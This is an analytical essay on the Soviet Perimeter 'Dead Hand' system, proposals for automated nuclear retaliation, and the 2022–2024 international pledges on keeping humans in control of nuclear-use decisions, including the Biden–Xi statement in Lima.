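Soviet forces rehearsed the procedure on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site that relayed the launch order to the second, a heavy missile in Kazakhstan that flew to Kamchatka. The exercise showed that the radio relay worked, but it can have shown little about the sensors because there was no attack for them to detect. Perimeter went on duty the next year, according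 to Beudot's history article *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

### The crew in the bunker

In Blair's account, a small team must be present in the bunker "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", and everything else is automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz instead describe a system in which the loss of contact transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker. The most concrete account comes from Daily Kos (2009), a political blog that is not an authority on Soviet command posts. In that version, three or four duty officers in a buried concrete globe check whether the switch is on, whether all communications with the leaders have stopped, and whether there is seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions are met, they may launch the command rockets.

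By that point the officers could not have checked their conclusion with anyone. In June 1980 a call to NORAD was enough to show that the missiles on the screens did not exist, but officers in the Perimeter bunker would have treated the lack of communication as evidence for launching.

Soviet officials also considered doing without the crew. Surikov told Hines that his team had designed a trigger that would fire the command rockets directly from the sensors if the leaders were dead or out of touch. His institute's director and the Communist Party official responsible for military industry approved the design. By Surikov's account, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but abandoned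 them as too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya report that several other interviewees believed the automatic trigger did enter service, for use only in a crisis. Despite his reported opposition to the trigger, Korobushin was the officer who had first told Hines that the system existed.

These accounts are from memory, and Hines reconstructed Surikov's from notes, but a document from the time supports Surikov. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, published an internal party paper from 1985 in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system that the top command would activate in a crisis. He would probably not have complained if such a system had already been in operation. The Soviets could have built one later, but Belyakov's complaint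 and the accounts of Surikov and Danilevich suggest that Perimeter more likely had a crew than not.

Podvig goes further and denies that Perimeter has any automatic response. He considers it only a communication system that sends orders by rocket when other lines are gone. He thinks Blair confused missiles that can launch without their local crews with a system that can launch without anyone's order. Podvig also told a reader of his website that the Soviets had not built a cobalt bomb to poison the planet with fallout, like the one in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Perimeter would have launched the missiles the country already had.

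Some of the remaining disagreement may be about what counts as automatic. An engineer could reasonably use the word for everything that happened after the General Staff sent its message, while an officer with a checklist might have felt that the decision was still to come.

Little is public about the system's present state. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still spending lavishly to modernise it. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's land-based missile forces in the 1990s, said in an interview shortly before August 2019 that Perimeter was functioning and had been improved, but that after a first strike Russia would have few missiles left for it to launch. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* notes that Yesin did not explain what he meant by "improved" or even "functioning". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of their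 study, say only that it may still be active in some form.

### Deciding in advance

The accounts leave very different amounts of judgement to people.

| Version of Perimeter | What commanders decide beforehand | What remains for someone to decide after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Podvig: a radio relay | Nothing that commits them to launch | Whether to launch |
| Schwartz and Horowitz: authority passes to the bunker | Whether to switch it on | Whether to launch |
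| Daily Kos: a checklist | Whether to switch it on | Whether the conditions hold |
| Blair: mechanical procedures | Whether to switch it on | Very little |
| Surikov's rejected trigger | Whether to switch it on | Nothing |

Every version except Surikov's trigger has a human in the loop, at least if the crew's steps are necessary for the launch. A government could even claim that a human controlled Surikov's trigger, because a person had to switch it on. But that person would be approving retaliation before any attack had happened, and if the system then mistook something else for an attack, the error might be discovered only after the launch.

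The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which human. Blair wrote that the General Staff activates Perimeter, and that the military in both countries held all the codes needed for a full-scale attack, whatever the public believed about presidential briefcases. From the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, senior American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's. A promise of human control would cover both an American general with staff, some surviving sources of information and the freedom to hold back, and an officer in the Perimeter bunker who may have had only a three-item checklist.

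Perimeter may nonetheless have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning and fears that the command system will not survive has a reason to fire at once. A leader who trusts Perimeter can switch it on and wait, then switch it off if the warning proves false. Surikov's account of why Soviet leaders leaned towards striking first suggests how much this could matter. The benefit depends on strict firing conditions, because if Perimeter fired on a mistaken reading, a decision to wait would end in a launch.

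### The case for an American Dead Hand

The best-known argument for automation in the United States is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argue that new weapons are reducing the time to respond, which is already half an hour or less in a ballistic missile attack. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might give no warning and could destroy parts of the command network before the main attack.

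In their account, deterrence depends on an enemy believing that it cannot destroy the United States by surprise, prevent retaliation or cut the president off from the forces. If an attack can happen faster than the president can respond, an enemy may stop believing this. They suggest that the president could decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. Because no delay or confusion in Washington could prevent the reply, a surprise attack would gain the enemy nothing.

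Lowther and McGiffin say this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the software would select the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. By most accounts, Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, whereas their system would act while the president was alive and the warheads were still in the air. Of the five stages, it would automate assessment and decision as well as detection and execution, and the president's only choice would be one made in advance, perhaps years before.

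Lowther and McGiffin hedge their proposal more than its title suggests. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised their solution as giving artificial intelligence "control over the launch button", but they list it as one of four options. The others are forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of pre-emption, and deploying missiles close to an adversary to put it under the same time pressure. They concede that AI's failures are "numerous" and that no program can learn nuclear war by repetition, as one can learn the board game Go. Their main concern, they write, is that current plans ignore the shrinking decision time. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". They returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks.

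Lowther and McGiffin's argument is strongest on the danger that an enemy could paralyse the command system without destroying the weapons, but it is weaker as a case for automation in particular. Submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so an enemy already has to expect a devastating reply unless it can silence everyone entitled to order one. More survivable communications or advance authority for commanders would also address that danger, and would leave the final decision to a person. They object that riding out a first strike means accepting many American deaths. But an automatic reply could save those people only by deterring the attack, because it would come after the enemy's missiles had been launched.

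Russia may have more to gain from automation than the United States. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes an argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. According to Burr and Savranskaya, geography made it hard for the Soviet Union to rely on submarines, so a strike on its land-based missiles and leaders threatened more of its ability to retaliate.

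An adversary must also know about such a system to be deterred by it. In the 1985 paper, Belyakov wanted the automated system switched on "with a notification to the adversary". The Soviet leadership did not announce Perimeter, so even if the system helped a launch order survive, it could have done little to deter an enemy who had not heard of it.

### Testing whether an automated threat works

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, tested whether people would behave differently if they knew about an automated system. They were more interested in coercion than defence. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicidal. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless someone programmed it to. Handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out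 of the window in a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. Some respondents read that Russia would carry out the threat through normal human channels. Others read that Russian AI would launch automatically once early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

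| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Text says a computer makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 39.1% automated, 38.5% human |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
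| Estimated chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 28.2% automated, 26.3% human (not significant) |

Each member of the public saw one kind of explicit threat. The members of Parliament saw both, in random order, because there were only 117 of them. Nine percentage points is about ten politicians, and the average shift on the original seven-point scale was only 0.18. Making a vague threat explicit, with Putin still in charge, shifted the politicians' answers about twice as much (0.39).

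The politicians' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or thought automation would give them an easier excuse to voters for backing down. The study did not test either explanation.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August article for a wider audience, call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also admit that a real government would struggle to prove it had such a system, because it would not share the source code and would have a reason to bluff if it expected the threat to work. The respondents did not have to consider that doubt, since the scenario stated that the system was on. The experiments also provide little evidence about Lowther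 and McGiffin's claim, because they tested a threat made to protect a conquest, not one made to deter a surprise attack on the homeland. The results give some reason to worry that a government might find automation tempting, and Russia has made no pledge against it.

### Accidents

Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless oppose building automated launch systems. They point to the flight-control software behind the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out huge sums in minutes. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system. They also cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its results contributed to the war scare of 1983. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, writing in War on the Rocks, add that automated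 systems often lack the wider understanding that let Petrov doubt his screen, and could pass a false alarm upwards or act on it.

A government considering an automated system has to weigh deterrence against such errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 and that the system would halve it. It would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If it launched by mistake more often than that, it would cause more wars than it prevented. Nobody can measure either rate, but American computers displayed false attacks on four days between November 1979 and June 1980.

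Perimeter's reported conditions would have screened out all four, and the Soviet alarm of 1983, because no weapon exploded. Lowther and McGiffin's system is meant to act before an explosion, so it would have to rely on the kind of data that was wrong each time. Perimeter's conditions are still dangerous, because they could be met with no American missile in the air. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could both silence the General Staff and set off the sensors.

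## The Western pledges of 2022 and the wording China declined in 2024

Every version of Perimeter required a person to trigger the launch, so a promise that covered only the decision to retaliate might have permitted all of them. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a broader promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), undertaking to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They submitted it as a working paper, dated 29 July, to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and commits them to pursue disarmament. The promise is one of nine items listed as ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and the paper does not mention AI.

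In January 2022 the leaders of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China and Russia, declared together that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and by July the three Western powers were writing without Russia and China. Their paper condemns Russia's "reckless nuclear actions", so Russia could hardly have joined it.

That October, the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear strategy, repeated the pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The pledge closes a paragraph meant to reassure readers about accidental launches. According to the same paragraph, American sensors give high confidence that an attack will be detected and characterised, the most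 plausible scenarios leave time for full deliberation, and the country does not rely on launching under attack. The paragraph does not mention AI either.

### What "informing" covers

Of the five stages from sensor to launch, "informing" covers the first three (detection, assessment and advice) and "executing" covers the last. Taken literally, the sentence omits the fourth, the launch decision. The three governments presumably saw no need to promise that a human would make that decision, since it belongs to a president or prime minister.

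The 2022 promise would rule out a warning chain with no people in it, because it requires human control over the actions that inform the leader. A promise about the decision alone would allow such a chain. The 2022 promise would also protect posts like Petrov's and those of the officers who compared the false displays of 1979 and 1980 with the raw sensor data.

The word "informing" is also broad enough to cover the software that worries Shanahan, which is outside the nuclear command system. Nothing in the 2022 wording limits the pledge to equipment that a military labels as nuclear. If a language model drafted an intelligence summary that proved critical to what a president believed about an attack, the pledge would apply to that summary.

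The pledge's meaning depends heavily on the word "critical", which neither document defines. Early-warning systems already raise alerts automatically. If "in the loop" has its strict meaning, that a machine must wait for human approval, then either these alerts are not critical or the United States was already breaking its pledge when it published it. The sensible reading is looser, and requires people to take part in each important function but not to approve every step. Under that reading, however, a government could satisfy the pledge with one officer who clicks "accept" on a merged assessment but cannot check it.

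The three governments also described their promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were recording what they already did rather than giving anything up. Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way to verify such commitments, and that some nuclear-armed states have not made them.

### The nuclear clause in the Political Declaration

On 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of twelve practices that the United States hoped other countries would adopt. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that one of them repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word. The sentence, now in a document about AI, began "States should" instead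 of "We will", so it applied to states in general rather than only to the countries that had made the 2022 pledge.

The summit also produced a much vaguer "call to action", which did not commit anyone to act. China endorsed it. In total, 57 governments did so, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an American international law journal. Russia was absent because the organisers had not invited it. The signatories said they would work to keep humans "responsible and accountable for decisions" when using military AI, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

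By the end of October, the United States had not announced any endorsements of its declaration. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris presented a revised version endorsed by more than 30 states. It listed ten practices and no longer included the nuclear clause.

Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's top arms control official, explained the removal later that month. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) quotes her as saying that many countries had welcomed the statement, but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. Officials took the wording out "so that it did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse". She did not say who had objected, or to what.

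Depp (2024), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. He does not name the states or cite a source, but his explanation fits the U.S. State Department (2023) list of endorsers, which includes Ireland, Malta and San Marino. All three belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Such a country would concede that states may use these weapons if it endorsed a clause on how they should reach "sovereign decisions" about using them. If Depp is right, the clause was dropped because opponents of nuclear weapons objected to it, not because governments wanted to automate the weapons. That is a more hopeful explanation than the one Breaking Defense suggested, that a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons had proved "too much for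 some countries".

The removal had little immediate effect because the only nuclear-armed endorsers were the three governments that had already made the promise in 2022. Depp counted more than 50 endorsers by March 2024, but they did not include India, Pakistan or Israel, none of which had made a statement about human control. The greater loss was that those countries no longer had a ready-made text to sign. Depp thought the promise should be revived in the regular talks among the five recognised nuclear powers, though he expected resistance from Russia, which he said champions systems that blur the line of human control.

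The final declaration still applies to software that informs leaders. Steene and Jenks (2023), whose commentary shares the declaration's title, explain that the term "military AI capabilities" includes decision support at all levels. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the declaration. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use such systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias, test the systems rigorously for a well-defined use, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications.

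The declaration does not exempt nuclear forces from these practices, so they would apply to a machine-learning program that sorts real missile tracks from false ones. They would make such a program safer, and a better-trained officer would be more likely to question it. But they do not specifically require an officer between the program and the president, as the deleted clause would have. Other countries would also have to trust that a state was complying, because the declaration calls for systems that the state's own defence personnel can audit, not outsiders.

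### Washington's request to China and Russia

Before President Biden met President Xi in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that the two were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads, according to Breaking Defense. They agreed only to have their experts discuss the risks of AI.

The Japan Times (2024) reported that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the declarations by the United States, France and Britain. The U.S. State Department's transcript, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), shows that the appeal was less formal than that suggests. Dean was answering a reporter who had asked whether keeping a human as the final decision-maker in military AI made sense at the speed of cyberattacks. He was not sure whether the question concerned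 nuclear weapons, but he restated the American commitment that in a case of nuclear use "that decision would only be made by a human being" and would never be left to AI. He said the United States had made this statement publicly with Britain and France and would welcome a similar one from China and Russia.

The three governments had promised human control over actions that inform and execute the decision, without mentioning AI, whereas Dean mentioned AI and limited the promise to the decision itself. He may have been speaking loosely, and he knew that machines can mislead their users, since he had brought up training against automation bias earlier in the call. Even so, the request China and Russia heard did not cover software at the first three stages. The American side had therefore put forward the narrower promise six months before the Lima statement.

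Neither country answered with a pledge that month. GZERO Media asked three analysts at its parent company, the political consultancy Eurasia Group, why. Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan thought Beijing already agreed with the principle. In March China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had called on countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. But Chan expected Beijing to hold back because of other disputes, over Washington's refusal to shrink its stockpile and its refusal to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Alex Brideau suggested that Moscow would rather bargain over the issue alongside its other quarrels with Washington than settle it separately.

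Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had given Breaking Defense a different explanation the previous autumn. He said that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules for military AI, and that it often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically loaded and lacking objective meaning.

Zhang's speech is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Early-warning software is not a weapon system, so his sentence may not cover it. Chinese diplomats have used narrow definitions in this field before. Breaking Defense notes that Beijing supports banning autonomous weapons but counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off, which excludes nearly everything a military would want to build.

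### The Seoul summit

South Korea hosted the second summit on military AI on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The summit produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which restored the sentence dropped from the Political Declaration. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) quotes a pledge of "human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", and the omitted words are the familiar ones about informing and executing sovereign decisions. The Blueprint added that this was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The addition answers the objection that Depp had described, and it may help explain why a large group of mostly non-nuclear states accepted the sentence in Seoul after a similar group had refused it the year before.

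| Text | Backers | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | The same, including decisions to stop |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | United States | As in the working paper |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 states by March 2024 | No nuclear clause |
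| Dean's request, May 2024 | United States | The decision |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states | As in the working paper |

Counts of the Seoul vote differ slightly. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* reports that 96 countries attended, 61 endorsed the Blueprint, and 30, including China, did not. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* lists Ukraine, France, Germany and the United Kingdom as signatories, and the United States also signed. Russia was again not invited.

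The Blueprint banned nothing, and most of it was about matters other than nuclear weapons, although the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) made the event sound like a vote on that one question. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, lists legal reviews and data governance as important points alongside the nuclear one. China may have disliked any of these. It had endorsed the 2023 call to action, which had no nuclear passage, so that passage may be why it declined the Blueprint, but the Blueprint was also more detailed than the call throughout.

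GZERO reported no explanation from Beijing, but it did report that the White House had already disclosed a Chinese refusal to commit to keeping nuclear decisions with humans. That summer Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's director of technology, had said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that every country should sign up to this. His wording was closer to the 2022 wording than Dean's answer in May was, because "near" would cover much of what happens before the launch order.

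Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan describe it as an echo of the 2022 working paper, but it omitted the part about informing that decision. China may have found the shorter sentence easier to accept because it did not cover decision support. It may equally have preferred a statement made by two presidents as equals to a document drafted at a summit run by American allies and partners. Because both the wording and the setting changed, the outcome does not show which of them Beijing had objected to.

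## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

American officials had wanted a promise like the one in Lima since at least June 2023. That month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the administration would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, he also announced a new effort to draw China into such talks. By the time Biden left office, the administration had obtained a one-sentence statement from China on human control of nuclear use.

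### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, after press reports raised hopes of a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. Each government issued a readout, its own summary of the meeting, which the other side does not sign or approve word for word. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to reduce its risks through talks between the two governments. It does not connect AI with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result modest and found the Chinese account vaguer.

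Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* found the lack of a nuclear pledge unsurprising because the two governments had apparently had few direct conversations about military AI. It also noted that the United States had already made the commitment on its own, so it would not have had to "give up" anything. That probably made the negotiation easier, but also harder, because Washington had no concession to offer in return for China's promise.

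The government talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Neither the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) nor the official Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), lists a defence ministry among the participants or mentions weapons. These accounts give little support to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), which describes the talks as focused on military uses of AI.

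The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said that the United Nations should lead on AI governance and objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), four attendees said that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Ryan Hass, director of the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

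The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that the real test was whether the talks would continue. Hass says the Biden administration tried only once.

The Geneva talks therefore do little to explain the Lima statement, which more likely came through the channel between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. After Woodside, Biden's aides had said that the two would keep talking. Sullivan later put the time spent negotiating the sentence at "nearly a year" in an interview on PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) and "more than a year" in an essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). Either way, most of the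 negotiating came after Woodside.

### The experts who had already agreed

A group outside government had accepted the principle before the presidents did. Since October 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security, in which academics and former officials talk without representing their governments. The participants had met 11 times by January 2025, when several of them described the work in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the group had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

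Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos on various topics, including how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, considered the memos on AI failures the most useful. He said that if each country believed the other did not understand the dangers, both would have a reason to cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about accidents that either country could have caused. The first set included AI and nuclear use. At later meetings, American and Chinese participants played on the same teams.

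The group also wrote a glossary, because its members had found they meant different things by the same words. One of the terms they discussed was "meaningful human control". Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, said the aim was both to agree on a definition and to work out why the two sides understood the term differently. The presidents later used "human control" without defining it.

By April 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the group had a common understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". This understanding concerned only the decision, as did Paul Dean's public request to China and Russia a few weeks later. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side of the dialogue, said in January 2025 that the presidents had endorsed the group's principle in Lima.

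Kahl was careful not to say that the dialogue caused the agreement, and the evidence would not support that claim. The American government had held this position publicly since 2022 and did not need the Brookings dialogue to reach it. The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing, because it let Chinese specialists explore the idea while leaving their government free to disown the result. None of the official accounts of the Lima meeting mentions the dialogue.

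### The meeting in Lima

Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. Biden had two months left in office. According to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio, Xi criticised the export controls in his opening remarks.

Sullivan briefed reporters afterwards, and the White House transcript is the fullest account of what the American side thought it had achieved. He said that the two countries had never made this statement together. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he answered that he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He explained that the purpose was to get the two governments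 to agree on something, and that a proposition neither would find hard to accept was "a good place to start".

He hoped for more work on avoiding nuclear mistakes but said that would be up to China. Asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would carry out the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not." Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had advised Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested".

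### Three official texts

In the American readout, the leaders "affirmed the need" to maintain human control. This is weaker than the wording Sullivan had described to reporters, whom he told that the readout would state the promise as an agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry used similar wording to the American readout in two texts it published on its English website on 17 November, a readout and a spokesperson's overview time-stamped about three and a half hours later.

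| Subject | White House (2024), readout | Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), readout | Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks so far | Candid and constructive; each side co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI | The same | The same |
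| AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate internationally, promote AI for good | Cooperate internationally and promote AI for good | Address risks, make AI safer, cooperate internationally, promote AI for good |
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision | Leaders "stressed" the same need | Leaders "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully; develop it in a prudent and responsible manner | No sentence | Consider the risks seriously; develop it with a prudent and responsible attitude |

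All three texts contain the phrase "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments are unlikely to have used the same ten words after only exchanging ideas, so their diplomats must have agreed on the wording in advance.

The Chinese readout omits both the clause on AI risks and safety and the sentence on military AI. Beijing cannot have rejected them, because the overview includes both and lists them among the "common understandings" reached at the meeting. But the readout is the main Chinese account, and anyone who read only that would not learn that Xi had discussed the risks of military AI. The ministry gave no reason for the difference. The overview also describes the proper attitude to military AI as "responsible", a word that Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had said Chinese diplomats often resist as politically loaded.

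The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a possible sign of reluctance in the placement of the nuclear line, which is the last sentence of the Chinese readout's main body. This is weak evidence, because the readout puts Xi's own remarks first and everything the leaders said jointly near the end. The verb "stressed" is no better as a clue, because the Chinese original has no separate verb corresponding to it. In that version, which Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua, the whole passage on AI is one long sentence, ending with a clause stating that human control of the decision should be maintained.

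The Chinese readout makes the connection to AI clearer, because its nuclear clause is part of a sentence about the two governments' dialogue on AI governance. The English nuclear sentence does not mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. Read alone, it would apply as much to Surikov's rejected trigger for Perimeter as to a modern AI system.

### What the sentence commits the two governments to

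The two sides signed nothing and issued no joint document, so the promise rests on these separate texts. They do not define "human control" or "decision", and they set up no inspections or follow-up body. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* stressed at the time that the statement was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow. A binding agreement would have been difficult in Washington too, because American law arguably prevents a president from accepting such a restriction without Congress, as Breaking Defense had noted a year earlier.

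Even as a political promise it is cautious. To affirm the need to "maintain" something is to approve of the present arrangement, whatever it is. The Western pledge of 2022 had said "we will" and had covered more than the decision. The Lima texts leave several parts of the path to nuclear use uncovered:

- Early warning. Software could report an attack without any officer checking it.
- Advice. A program could choose which options a leader sees, rank them and estimate the casualties for each.
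- Delegated authority. The texts do not say which human must decide, or when, so they allow advance permission of the kind American commanders held in the Cold War.
- Execution, and the decision to stop. The American policy of 2022 covers both.
- Conventional weapons that affect nuclear forces. An AI-guided drone that sank a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, or a cyberattack that blinded a warning satellite, could push a leader towards nuclear use without breaking the promise.

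The Brookings–Tsinghua group had already worked through scenarios in which AI-enabled conventional weapons went wrong and a war escalated. The statement's sentence on military AI is the only one that covers such cases, early warning or decision support, and it amounts to a promise to be careful.

People who cite the statement often overstate its scope. The Los Angeles Times wrote that both sides had agreed to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons", which would exclude AI from warning systems and communications. Shanahan cited the Lima statement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, although the texts do not mention execution. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) stays closer to the wording, saying that humans would always make the final decision. In a dispute,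 an American official who believed the newspaper's version might accuse China of breaking its word by using machine learning to track missiles, and Beijing could truthfully reply that the statement did not rule this out.

### Why Beijing agreed

Two months earlier, China had declined the Seoul text, which had a broader nuclear clause. Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether and how Beijing's position had changed. He told them to ask the Chinese and added, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Neither Chinese text gives a reason, so every explanation comes from outsiders or the American side.

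Zhao had described Beijing's earlier reservations in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He said that Chinese nuclear experts largely supported the principle, but that the government might fear that accepting it would bring pressure to reveal more about its weapons and command system. He also thought that China was delaying joining international rules to protest against the chip controls. The protest alone cannot explain why China changed its position, because Biden defended the controls to Xi at the same meeting. The fear of transparency fits the change better, because the sentence Xi accepted does not require any disclosure.

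In his account, Sullivan mostly explains why the agreement took so long. He says Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

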